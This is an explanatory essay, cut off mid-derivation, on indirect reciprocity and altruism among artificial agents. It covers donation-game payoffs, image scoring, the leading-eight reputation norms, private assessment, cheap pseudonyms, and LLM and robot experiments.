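# Indirect reciprocity and altruism among artificial agents

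## What would count as altruism in a machine, and what would it mean to do without human norms?

In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps a stranger, and third parties who hear about it help the agent in return. Biologists and game theorists developed the idea to explain why people are kind to others they will probably not see again. Researchers now put software in the same position. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) built small societies of agents, each a large language model (a program that has learnt from a vast body of text how to continue a passage) playing under its own name. In one sample prompt, an agent holds 74 units of a resource and its partner for the round holds 56. The partner gave away 60% of its holdings in the previous round. The partner will receive twice whatever the agent gives up. The schedule of pairings ensures that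 the two will never meet again, and the agent is instructed to finish with as many units as possible.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, gave away roughly half of their holdings on average in the first generation of play, even though giving looks like a plain mistake under their instructions.

### The donation game

Most research on the subject simplifies the situation to the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If b = 5 and c = 1, a donor that helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes. When there is only one round, the donor gets nothing in return for helping, so an agent that maximizes its own payoff refuses.

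The dilemma is easier to see when two agents each decide, at the same moment, whether to help the other. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* sets out the game in this form. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs to the agent making the choice are:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 4 | −1 |
| Agent refuses | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the other agent does, refusing gives an agent 1 more than helping. Both agents can work this out, so both refuse and get 0, when each could have had 4 if both had helped.

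*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) extends the reasoning to a whole population. Suppose that i of the N agents are unconditional helpers, which help everyone, and the rest are defectors, which accept help and never give it. A helper's average payoff is then b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c, and a defector's is bi/(N − 1). With b = 5 and c = 1, in a population of 100 that is half helpers, a helper gets about 1.47 and a defector 2.53. The gap is always c + b/(N − 1), however many helpers there are. The first term is the cost of helping, and the second, smaller term arises because a helper cannot receive its own help. If behaviour with a higher payoff spreads, the helpers eventually disappear. Agents average 4 in a population of helpers and 0 in a population of defectors, so selection lowers the average payoff.

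*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which no pair meets twice. It proves that if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, the only equilibrium among self-interested agents is for everyone to refuse to help, even when the game has no last round. Either someone else has to learn what the donor did, or the help has to come from something other than self-interest.

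Experimenters vary the game a lot. Vallinder and Hughes let donors choose how much to give, and the recipient gets double that amount, so b is only twice c. The ratio of 5 to 1 favors cooperation more.

### Costs and benefits, not motives

In everyday speech, an act is altruistic only if the actor meant to help. Biologists dropped that condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, partly because some of their best examples are insects. They judge whether an act is altruistic by its effects on the reproductive success of the two parties.

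Altruism in machines can be measured by what the actor loses and what the recipient gains, without judging motives. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes altruistic behaviour in robots whose controllers had fewer than 15 artificial neurons, and this measure avoids the question of whether such robots wish their neighbours well. A language model poses the opposite difficulty, since it can write warm reasons for anything, including a refusal. The same measure applies to both, though what is counted differs between experiments. For a robot it is a score that decides whether its design enters the next generation, for a learning program it is accumulated reward, and for the agents of Vallinder and Hughes it is units of the resource.

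The definition leaves open the period over which to count an act's effects. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, insist on the actor's whole lifetime. They sort social behaviour by its lifetime effect on each party: an act that benefits both is mutually beneficial, one that benefits the actor at the recipient's expense is selfish, one that harms both is spiteful, and only one that leaves the actor worse off and the recipient better off is altruistic. Counted this way, "reciprocal altruism", a term the biologist Robert Trivers introduced in 1971, is a misnomer, because an agent that gives up 1 unit today and receives 5 next week as a result ends up better off.

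Nowak uses the word more loosely, referring to the cost and benefit of "the altruistic act" in his rules for reciprocity as well as in his rule for relatives. In this wider sense, an altruistic act is any act that benefits another at a cost to the actor, whatever the motive and whether or not the actor gets anything in return. This sense is more convenient for experiments, because an observer can see a donation at once but may have to wait a long time to learn whether the donor gained from it. But West and colleagues are right that it covers two very different kinds of help, one that never benefits the helper and one that eventually brings the helper a net benefit.

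One way to tell altruism from investment is to remove any chance of repayment, since help given as an investment should then stop. Zhu and colleagues report that language models built for step-by-step reasoning tend to withhold help when it can't be repaid and give it when a reputation is at stake, while ordinary chat models often give in both cases. The chat models' donations are altruistic even by the strict standard of West and colleagues, at least within the game, though the models may give only because training made them habitually agreeable.

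Whether an act counts as altruism also depends on what its outcome is compared with. West and colleagues describe a pair in which one member gives up x to produce 3x, which the two share equally. With x = 1, the contributor ends up 0.5 ahead and its idle partner 1.5 ahead. Some biologists would call this behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the contributor does worse than its partner, but West and colleagues count it as mutual benefit because the contributor does better than if it had done nothing. Likewise, a generous agent that finishes behind its neighbours in a simulation isn't necessarily altruistic, since it may still have gained by being generous.

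### Where repayment can come from

In direct reciprocity, the simplest case, I help you because you helped me. It needs the same two agents to meet again, and under Nowak's rule the probability of that must exceed c/b, which is one in five when b = 5 and c = 1. In the game with 74 units, the probability of meeting again is zero.

In indirect reciprocity, I help you because you have a reputation for helping others, whereas direct reciprocity depends on our meeting again. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

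In upstream reciprocity, I help someone because somebody else helped me, so nobody needs to know the recipient's past. People behave this way in experiments, but Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, notes that in most theories it works only in small groups or with the support of some other mechanism. A favour passed along a long chain of strangers is unlikely to return to the person who started it.

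Kin selection does not require repayment. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it, provided they are related closely enough for their benefit to outweigh the helper's loss (Hamilton's rule). That loss may be permanent, and kin selection is the standard explanation of altruism in this strict sense. The explanation carries over fairly readily to machines because engineers can make exact copies of a robot's controller.

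### How behaviour spreads among machines

Theories of cooperation explain which behaviour becomes more common, so they must include a process that copies or changes behaviour. Nowak writes that reproduction in his models "can be genetic or cultural". Machine behaviour can be copied or changed in at least three ways.

In evolutionary robotics, as Floreano and Keller describe it, experimenters select genomes. Each genome is a string of characters that sets the strength of the connections in the small neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. The first generation has random genomes and moves about aimlessly. The experimenters score each robot on a task, recombine the best performers' genomes in pairs, alter a few characters at random, load the results into the next generation and repeat the cycle. In one early experiment, populations of 80 robots went from random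 motion to driving round a maze without collisions in fewer than 100 generations. No robot in these studies learnt anything during its own life. Because whole genomes pass from one generation to the next, kin selection can operate, and the robots did evolve altruism when the members of a group were related.

A program that learns from reward acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its own parameters to earn more, without needing to copy other agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a donation game with reputations. A donor chooses a contribution between 0 and 1, which immediately reduces its own reward. The recipient then emits a signal, also between 0 and 1, which is added to the donor's public record. Some rounds later, a different agent reads that record and decides how much to give the donor. Learning is hard here because the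 loss from giving is immediate, while the benefit depends on one agent's judgement and another's later decision, and is mixed with the effects of everything else the learner has done. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. The standard trial-and-error methods they tested tended to settle on the same response to every agent.

Language-model agents can also pass on written strategies. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, twelve agents each write a strategy before play begins. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, planned to give 20% at first, then to give 10% more if the recipient had recently donated over half of its holdings and 10% less if it had not. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions of their own, and the cycle runs for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes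 point out that this meets the usual conditions for evolution, because randomness in the model's word choice creates variation, the prompt transmits strategies, and keeping only the richest agents selects among them. They compare the break between generations to users leaving an assistant that serves them badly for another.

Only a sentence or two of English passes from one agent to the next here. The underlying model doesn't change, and it keeps everything it learned from its training text. A robot with a random genome starts with none of that, so a rule for treating strangers means something different in the two cases.

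### Three meanings of "without shared human norms"

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) divides a social norm into an action rule, which tells an agent how to treat others given their reputations, and an assessment rule, which observers use to decide whether an action makes the actor good or bad. The assessment rule raises the question of human norms. If an agent refuses to help a notorious defector, the simplest norm, image scoring, makes the agent bad, because it counts every refusal as bad. Under other norms, the agent did nothing wrong. The payoffs of 5 and 1 don't determine which verdict is correct, so a population has to get its assessment rule from somewhere else or do without one.

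In the most literal sense, doing without human norms means that the agents share no assessment rule. They may not judge one another at all, like robots that push objects around an arena, or each may judge by its own standard. Theorists have rather neglected the second case. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025), standard models impose the same norm on every agent from outside, despite experimental evidence that people's norms differ. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) note in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that agents with an identical norm can still hold different opinions of the same agent when their information is private or unreliable, so disagreement about individuals does not imply the lack of a common rule.

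Agents might instead share a rule that they arrived at themselves, through selection or reward. It might or might not resemble anything people use. This standard is demanding, and results that seem to meet it need a close look. The learner in Lin and colleagues' study, for example, decodes an existing convention rather than creating a new one. It starts with no idea what a signal of 1 or 0 means and works it out from the signal's effect on reward, but the agents around it already follow fixed norms that theorists had written down years before.

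Language models may also absorb a rule from human text without anyone telling them one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps or refuses to help another, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. The prompts supplied no norm, but the models' answers followed recognisable ones. Nearly every model approved of helping a person of good reputation and disapproved of refusing. Pires and colleagues did not trace these verdicts to particular training data, and developers' tuning after the initial training could also have shaped them. Still, human writing is the obvious source. Such agents lack human norms only in the sense that the experimenter left them out of the prompt.

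These meanings can overlap. The models in that study agreed far less about how to treat people of bad reputation, so a mixed population of them could have absorbed its rules from human text and still share no single rule. A rule absorbed from human text is also easy to mistake for one the machines invented. Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents no formula for reputation, to see whether one would emerge, but they warn that some games may be over-represented in a model's training data. An agent that writes a shrewd strategy for the donation game may therefore be drawing on a very similar one from its training data rather than working it out.

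## How can reputation make it pay to help strangers?

A self-interested agent has no reason to donate to a recipient it will never meet again if only the two of them see the donation. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) analyzes what happens when other agents can also find out about it. Its measure of reputation is about the simplest possible, a running tally that rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses.

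### Image scoring

Every agent starts with an image score of 0. Suppose A meets B and has the chance to help. If A helps, at cost c to itself, B receives the benefit b and observers add 1 to A's score. If A refuses, they subtract 1. B's score stays the same because B had no decision to make. Later A needs help, and the possible donor is C, which has never dealt with A. C looks up A's score and helps if it is at least k, a threshold that is C's entire strategy. C's choice then changes C's own score, which D will look up when C needs help. In this way C, rather than B, repays A for helping B.

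An agent with a very low k helps everyone, and an agent with a k above the highest possible score is a defector. Discriminators have a k in between and help recipients in good standing but refuse those they know to be bad.

Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 agents with random values of k and a benefit ten times the cost. In each generation they drew 125 donor-recipient pairs, so the average agent took part in only 2.5 meetings, and agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 150 generations almost every agent had k = 0, and by generation 166 all the other strategies had died out. An agent with k = 0 helps anyone whose score isn't negative, and this is the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers. The same two agents almost never met twice, so direct reciprocity can't explain the result.

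Reputation makes it pay to help strangers only if donors consider the recipient's score. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated agents that considered only their own score and helped when they needed to improve it. Fewer than 0.1% of meetings then ended in help, compared with 55% to 80% when agents considered both scores. Agents that ignore the recipient's score help defectors as readily as helpers, so a good reputation brings no reward.

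### How well known a reputation has to be

In the first of those simulations, every agent could see every score. To find out how much knowledge is necessary, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to good or bad, depending on what the agent did the last time it was a donor. They let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. A donor that doesn't know the score assumes it is good.

Imagine a population made up entirely of discriminators in good standing, and count what an agent earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient. As a donor it pays c, since everyone it meets is good. As a recipient it gets b. Its total is b − c. Now put a single defector among them. It pays nothing as a donor. As a recipient it meets a donor that knows its record with probability q and refuses, and otherwise it gets b, so on average it earns b(1 − q). The discriminators do better if

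b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to qb > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 4 and a defector earns 5(1 − q), so q must exceed 0.2. With b = 2, a discriminator earns only 1, so q must exceed 0.5. Games that double every gift, like the one Vallinder and Hughes gave their language models, therefore require a fairly high q. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) modeled partial knowledge differently in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* and got results consistent with the same condition.

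The calculation takes for granted that the defector already has a record. A new defector doesn't, and it can collect help until its first refusal, so agents have to stay around long enough for its reputation to catch up with it. If each round puts an agent in one of the two roles and the game ends at random, Nowak and Sigmund find that the average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c). For the two examples this gives:

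| Chance that a donor knows the record (q) | Average rounds needed, b = 5, c = 1 | Average rounds needed, b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | no number is enough |
| 0.3 | 5 | no number is enough |
| 0.21 | 41 | no number is enough |

A population that only just satisfies qb > c thus needs very long-lived agents. It must also start with enough discriminators. In a version with exactly two rounds, where every agent gives and receives once per round and donors know every record, discriminators increase relative to defectors only if they make up more than c/(b − c) of the two groups combined, which is a quarter when b = 5 and c = 1. Below that share, too few donors base their help on reputation for a good name to bring an agent more than it gives up to earn one.

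Group size matters for a related reason. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each donation or refusal, however large the group was. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Agents had the same number of meetings in all three, but ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 and only a tenth of a group of 100, so a donor in the larger group was much less likely to know how the recipient had acted before.

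### Acts that nobody sees

A donor may not know how a recipient acted, either because it hasn't checked the record or because the act was never recorded. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) studies the second case. Its agents usually follow a norm, but with some probability they cheat by refusing to help, whatever the recipient's reputation. The population discovers each cheat with a fixed probability, and if it doesn't, everyone judges the agent as though it had followed the norm.

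Suppose everyone is honest and a few mutants appear that cheat slightly more often. Each extra cheat saves the mutant c. If others discover it, the mutant loses its good reputation and with it a benefit b. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta show that the honest population survives if the chance of discovery multiplied by b is greater than c.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, rb > c, with the chance of discovery in place of the relatedness r. Nowak and Sigmund had noticed the same parallel for q and described it as replacing relatedness with acquaintance. The parallel is only mathematical. Reputation works among strangers but fails when nobody is watching, while robots that carry copies of one controller can satisfy Hamilton's rule unobserved.

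The simple form of the rule holds only when cheating is rare. If agents already cheat half the time, the minimum chance of discovery for b = 5 and c = 1 rises from 0.2 to between 0.33 and 0.45, according to Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's formulas. A good reputation is worth less in such a population because even agents that have one get no help half the time. Below that minimum, each successful mutant cheats more than the last until nobody helps at all. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention a human case, the Yámana of Patagonia, who routinely shared food with non-relatives and excluded people who didn't. Some reportedly cheated anyway when they had caught something easy to hide.

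Their result also depends on the norm. They derived it for eight strategies whose norms let an agent refuse to help a bad recipient without losing its own good reputation. Under image scoring, that refusal would hurt the agent's reputation.

### The price of refusing a defector

The derivation of qb > c left out what happens after a discriminator rightly refuses to help a known defector. Under image scoring, every refusal counts as bad, so the discriminator gets a bad score and the next donor may refuse to help it.

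Refusing to help the defector saves the discriminator c. If nearly all the other agents are discriminators, refusing also loses it b whenever the next donor knows its score, an expected loss of qb. A discriminator that cares only about its own payoff should therefore refuse only if c is greater than qb, which is the opposite of the condition for reputation to work. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, it saves 1 by refusing but can expect to lose 2.5, so it would do better to help the defector.

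In *The basis of morality*, Sigmund (2015) concedes that an agent that wants as much help as possible from discriminators should stop discriminating, but that once agents do so, exploiters go unpunished and spread. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein were among the theorists who doubted image scoring for this kind of reason in 2001.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, found that discriminators never earn the highest payoff, even though they are the only agents that make a good reputation worth having. A discriminator helps in some of its meetings and refuses in the rest. Other agents treat it like an unconditional helper after it has helped and like a defector after it has refused, so its payoff always lies between the payoffs of those two types. Unconditional helpers do best when a good reputation brings more benefit than an agent gives up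 by helping, and defectors do best when it doesn't.

Discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors all do equally well when discriminators make up c/(qb) of the population, or 40% with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5. (This ignores a small correction for donations that fail by accident.) If there are more discriminators than that, unconditional helpers gradually displace them until the discriminators' share falls to that level. Any small random drop below it then lets defectors take over. Brandt and Sigmund found that this happens regardless of how the number of rounds varies and whether discriminators trust or distrust strangers.

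Accidents cause much of the damage to cooperation. If a donor means to help but fails, perhaps because it has nothing to give, observers see a refusal and mark the donor as bad. The next discriminator to meet that donor refuses to help it, and is marked as bad too. In a population consisting only of discriminators that know every score, if 1% of donations fail, Brandt and Sigmund's equations imply that the share of agents in good standing shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, only about 37% are still good, even though no agent tried to exploit another.

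Far more agents stay in good standing if donors sometimes don't know the recipient's score. When donors know it 90% of the time, the share in good standing settles at about 91%, because a donor that doesn't know a recipient is bad helps it and so regains its own good standing. Even so, Panchanathan and Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once agents make errors.

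The obvious fix is a norm that excuses justified refusals, but observers must then know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. To make plain image scoring work without this extra information, Brandt and Sigmund assumed that an agent gets to know more of the others as it grows older. Each round, a discriminator saves c by refusing recipients it recognises as bad, while others refuse it for what it did in the previous round, when it recognised fewer. Over a lifetime, it saves slightly more than it loses from being refused.

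Let q now be the average chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, and let s be that average with every agent's knowledge set back by one round. Because knowledge grows, s is smaller than q. Discriminators do as well as unconditional helpers when they make up c/(sb) of the population. Defectors can keep up only if discriminators make up no more than about c/(qb). With b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and s = 0.4, those shares are 50% and 40%. Selection holds discriminators at 50%, with unconditional helpers as the other half, and a defector that appears there does worse than either, provided that agents live for enough rounds.

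So image scoring can work, but the margin in this example is ten percentage points, and it narrows if agents make new acquaintances slowly. A population of defectors is stable under the same assumptions, so enough agents must cooperate from the start. Brandt and Sigmund's argument is mathematical, and they don't measure how fast anyone's circle of acquaintances grows.

People reward those who have helped others, whatever the theory of image scoring implies. Sigmund reports that in experiments, people often become more than twice as likely to help when they know that others will hear about it. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) raises the possibility that the people in those experiments were using a more forgiving norm, so the results don't settle whether image scoring is stable.

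### What machines can supply, and what they can't

Sigmund quotes a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity takes a face and indirect reciprocity takes a name. Programs on a shared platform have account identifiers that serve as names, and the platform can log every transfer between them. An agent can search years of these records in a moment, so it can easily check a recipient's past recipients, which Sigmund doubts people can do under normal conditions. With such a log, q can be close to 1, and then qb > c holds even when the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost.

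A complete log doesn't fix the flaw in image scoring, however, and in some ways makes it worse. Brandt and Sigmund's proposed solution works only if agents' knowledge grows over time. A program that can read the whole log on its first day already knows as much as it ever will, so s equals q and the safe margin disappears. The log also removes the occasional ignorance that let discriminators restore their reputations after an accident. Machines with perfect records would therefore have a greater need than people for a norm that excuses justified refusals, though they could also apply it more easily.

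Names are useful only if agents keep them. A defector that opens a new account whenever it needs help always looks like a stranger, so a trusting discriminator, which helps strangers, will always help it. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for people on the internet, and it is at least as serious for software that can register accounts automatically. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Honest newcomers have to accept this treatment too, which is the social cost in the title.

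The donation game gives a rough idea of how often donors must refuse strangers for discriminators to do better than defectors who change names. If donors help strangers with probability t, a defector with an endless supply of free names earns tb, while an established discriminator earns b − c. The discriminator earns more only if the chance that a donor refuses a stranger, 1 − t, is greater than c/b. With c = 1, donors must refuse more than one stranger in five when b = 5, and more than one in two when b = 2. Nowak and Sigmund had found that selection favours discriminators that trust strangers completely, but their agents could not change names. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* adds name-changing to a model of indirect reciprocity, and likewise finds that discriminators beat name-changers only if they seldom help strangers, and that refusing strangers lowers welfare.

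Charging for accounts is an alternative. If donors help every stranger, a defector that buys a new name each time earns b minus the price, so the price has to be higher than c, the cost of the help the defector avoids giving.

Reports are harder to secure than names, because a digital signature can prove which agent wrote a report but not that the report is true. A platform can log a transfer of resources, but much of the help that one program might give another, such as advice or a careful check of its work, leaves no record of its quality. Observers then depend on what other agents tell them, and Brandt and Sigmund warn that rumour makes both misperception and manipulation more likely. Suppose that an agent that always helps still gets a bad name from false reports with probability e. It then earns b(1 − e) − c, which is more than a defector earns only if q − e is greater than c/b. If one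 helper in ten has an undeserved bad name, q must exceed 0.3 instead of 0.2 when b = 5 and c = 1, and 0.6 instead of 0.5 when b = 2 and c = 1.

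## Do agents have to agree on who is good?

To excuse justified refusals, which image scoring punishes, observers have to consider the recipient's standing as well. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, two numbers are then enough to describe a norm: the chance that a donor gets a good name by helping a bad recipient, and the chance that it gets one by refusing. (Helping a good recipient is always good, and refusing one is always bad.) Setting each number to 0 or 1 gives four norms:

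| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under shunning, a donor that meets a bad recipient is judged bad whatever it does. Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor can refuse to help a bad recipient and keep its good reputation, which Lin and colleagues call justified punishment.

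### The leading eight

The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every norm of this general kind that keeps a population cooperating. They let observers consider the donor's own standing too, so an assessment rule has to cover eight situations, one for each combination of a good or bad donor, a good or bad recipient, and a decision to help or refuse. An action rule specifies whether the donor should help in each of the four combinations of donor and recipient standing. With two possible answers in each of these twelve cases, there are 2^12, or 4,096, combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that only eight of them, known as the leading eight, sustain a high level of cooperation and keep other strategies from spreading, even when agents make mistakes.

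Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, set out what the eight have in common. Whatever its earlier reputation, a donor becomes good if it helps a good recipient and bad if it refuses one. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. These rules settle five of the eight possible cases. The other three are a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses one. Each of these three can be judged good or bad, which gives the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

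Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the leading eight norms that ignore the donor's own standing. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight, because under both a donor loses its good standing when it justifiably refuses to help. Glynatsi and colleagues mathematically characterised all the stable norms for several types of error and found the same eight.

These results assume public assessment, in which the whole population shares one opinion of each agent. In a typical model, a single observer watches each encounter and reports its judgment to everyone, so everyone shares its mistakes. If it wrongly reports that B is bad, the next donor refuses to help B, and the whole population approves.

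### How one disagreement spreads

Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own list of who is good. Suppose that all agents use stern judging and see every act correctly from now on, but C thinks B is bad and D thinks B is good, perhaps because D missed something that B did earlier. A then refuses to help B, and two more encounters follow:

| Encounter | C's verdict on the donor | D's verdict on the donor |
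|---|---|---|
| A refuses B | A is good, because B is bad | A is bad, because B is good |
| C helps A | C is good, because A is good | C is bad, because A is bad |
| D refuses C | D is bad, because C is good | D is good, because C is bad |

The disagreement started with B and now extends to A, C and D. C and D each consider themselves good and the other bad, although both have followed the same norm correctly. Other agents will side with C or D depending on what they thought of B.

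Simple standing would have stopped the disagreement at the second encounter, because helping is always good under that norm and D would have judged C good. The disagreement could still have spread through refusals. If D had met A, D would have refused to help, and C would have marked D as bad. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how fast the leading eight recover from a single disagreement, and finds that the key factor is the verdict on a good donor that helps a bad recipient, which in the example is D's verdict on C.

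Private assessment also makes it risky to refuse to help a defector, a problem known as the punishment dilemma. Suppose a donor meets a recipient that it considers bad, while a share x of the other agents consider the recipient good. Everyone sees what the donor does, and one of these other agents, picked at random, later decides whether to help the donor. Under simple standing, refusing saves the donor c but loses it b with probability x. Refusing is therefore better only if x is below c/b, or 20% with b = 5 and c = 1. If x is higher, the donor does better by helping an agent that it believes to be a defector, which allows defectors to do well.

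Stern judging gives the donor more reason to refuse, because observers who think the recipient is bad will also judge the donor bad for helping. Refusing is the better choice as long as x is below (b + c)/2b, which is 60% in the same example. But when opinion of the recipient is evenly split, half the population will judge the donor bad whether it helps or refuses.

The donor's own opinion of the recipient doesn't appear in either condition, so it matters only as a clue to what others think. If opinions were uncorrelated, a self-interested donor would have no reason to treat agents it considers good differently from agents it considers bad. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) concludes from a general analysis that some degree of agreement is crucial for stable cooperation but not sufficient, and that agreement becomes harder to reach as groups grow.

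### What happens in simulated populations

Hilbe and colleagues tested all of the leading eight under private assessment. In their main simulations, each bystander has a 90% chance of seeing an act, and anyone who sees it has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. These mistakes are independent, so two witnesses of the same act can disagree about what happened.

In the first simulations, every agent's strategy was fixed, and the population of 90 had equal numbers of agents using one of the eight norms, unconditional helpers and defectors. After two million encounters, agents using stern judging were in effect labelling everyone at random, while agents using a related norm called judging considered everyone bad. Agents using any of four norms, including simple standing and stern judging, considered defectors good between 31% and 50% of the time. Under these four norms, a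 bad agent that refuses to help another bad agent becomes good, so defectors can become good by refusing to help one another.

Agents could then switch strategies, usually by copying others with higher payoffs. With 50 agents, b = 5 and c = 1, the population spent its time as follows:

| Norm available | Using the norm | Unconditional helpers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
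| Judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The three members of the leading eight without common names reached 30%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The 50% for judging is misleading, because agents that consider everyone bad never help anyone.

Consistent standing did best. It resembles stern judging when the donor is good, but under it a bad donor should help a bad recipient. Even so, agents rarely cooperated in more than 65% of encounters. A population using consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before it has finished. Hilbe and colleagues also found that a mutant norm that differs from it in one entry may be able to take over.

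*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports a proof that simple standing can be stable under private assessment, while stern judging can't. The simulation result for simple standing seems to conflict with this, but the proof concerns a population in which nearly everyone already uses the norm. The simulations also include periods when everyone defects, and a single agent using simple standing then had less than one chance in a thousand of taking over. Simple standing may therefore suit agents whose designers give it to all of them at the start, but be nearly useless to agents that have to discover it among defectors.

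The agents in these simulations form their opinions independently, without talking to one another. Hilbe and colleagues point out that norms that fail under these conditions might sustain full cooperation if agents discussed what they saw.

### Living with disagreement, or removing it

Forgiveness makes direct reciprocity much more robust to mistakes, but Schmid and colleagues found that it usually did harm when they added it to the leading eight. In one test with errors of 5%, agents using one of these norms considered each other bad 11.6% of the time and defectors good 7.5% of the time. When observers also randomly overlooked 5% of bad acts, the figures rose to 12.5% and 13.9%. An observer that has forgiven a defector disagrees with all those that haven't, and will condemn them when they refuse to help the defector. When the agents instead kept their opinions strict but occasionally helped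 a recipient they considered bad, the figures were slightly lower than in the original test, at 10.9% and 7.4%, but even at its best this generosity didn't lead to full cooperation.

Tolerance works better with more evidence. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, studied agents with plenty of information about one another. The title of the University of Pennsylvania's *A method of ‘look twice, forgive once’ can sustain social cooperation* describes their remedy. Suppose each look at a helpful agent has an independent 10% chance of leaving a bad impression. If observers look once, two of them disagree about that agent 18% of the time. If they look at two acts and condemn the agent only when both seem bad, they disagree about 2% of the time. However, if each look at a defector has a 10% chance of leaving a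 good impression, the defector now passes as good 19% of the time instead of 10%. A program could check three acts in a log and go with the majority, which would reduce both kinds of mistake from 10% to 2.8%.

Graded scores can also soften the effect of a mistake, because one misread act then moves a reputation by a point instead of turning good into bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes this remedy. It probably has a drawback as well, because according to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, the less a reputation responds to what an agent does, the larger b has to be relative to c.

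An alternative is to restore a common opinion. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models a public institution that judges everyone and broadcasts the results, and examines how altruism can emerge as people come to trust it. An agent that follows the broadcasts can refuse a bad recipient without guessing what others think, because they have heard the same verdict. The institution can make mistakes without starting a feud, but if it wrongly condemns an agent, everyone will consider that agent bad. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) studies gossip as a way for agents to align their private views without a central judge.

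The simplest way for programs to agree may be to compute reputations from the same records. Two agents that start with the same opinions, read the same complete log and apply the same fixed rule will reach the same verdicts. If their rules differ, they can still disagree, even with a perfect log.

### A norm that ignores the recipient

In the example of A, B, C and D, the disagreement spread because each verdict on a donor depended on an earlier verdict on the recipient. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium without that dependence. Under its norm, Generous Scoring, a donor that helps is good, as in image scoring, but an observer forgives each refusal with a fixed probability f. Disagreement about a recipient therefore doesn't spread to the donor, although observers can still reach different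 verdicts by misreading an act or by forgiving at random.

The value of f has to be right. Let e be the chance that an observer misreads an act. Helping instead of refusing then raises a donor's chance of a good name by (1 − 2e)(1 − f). In a large population, the equilibrium requires

b(1 − 2e)(1 − f) = c.

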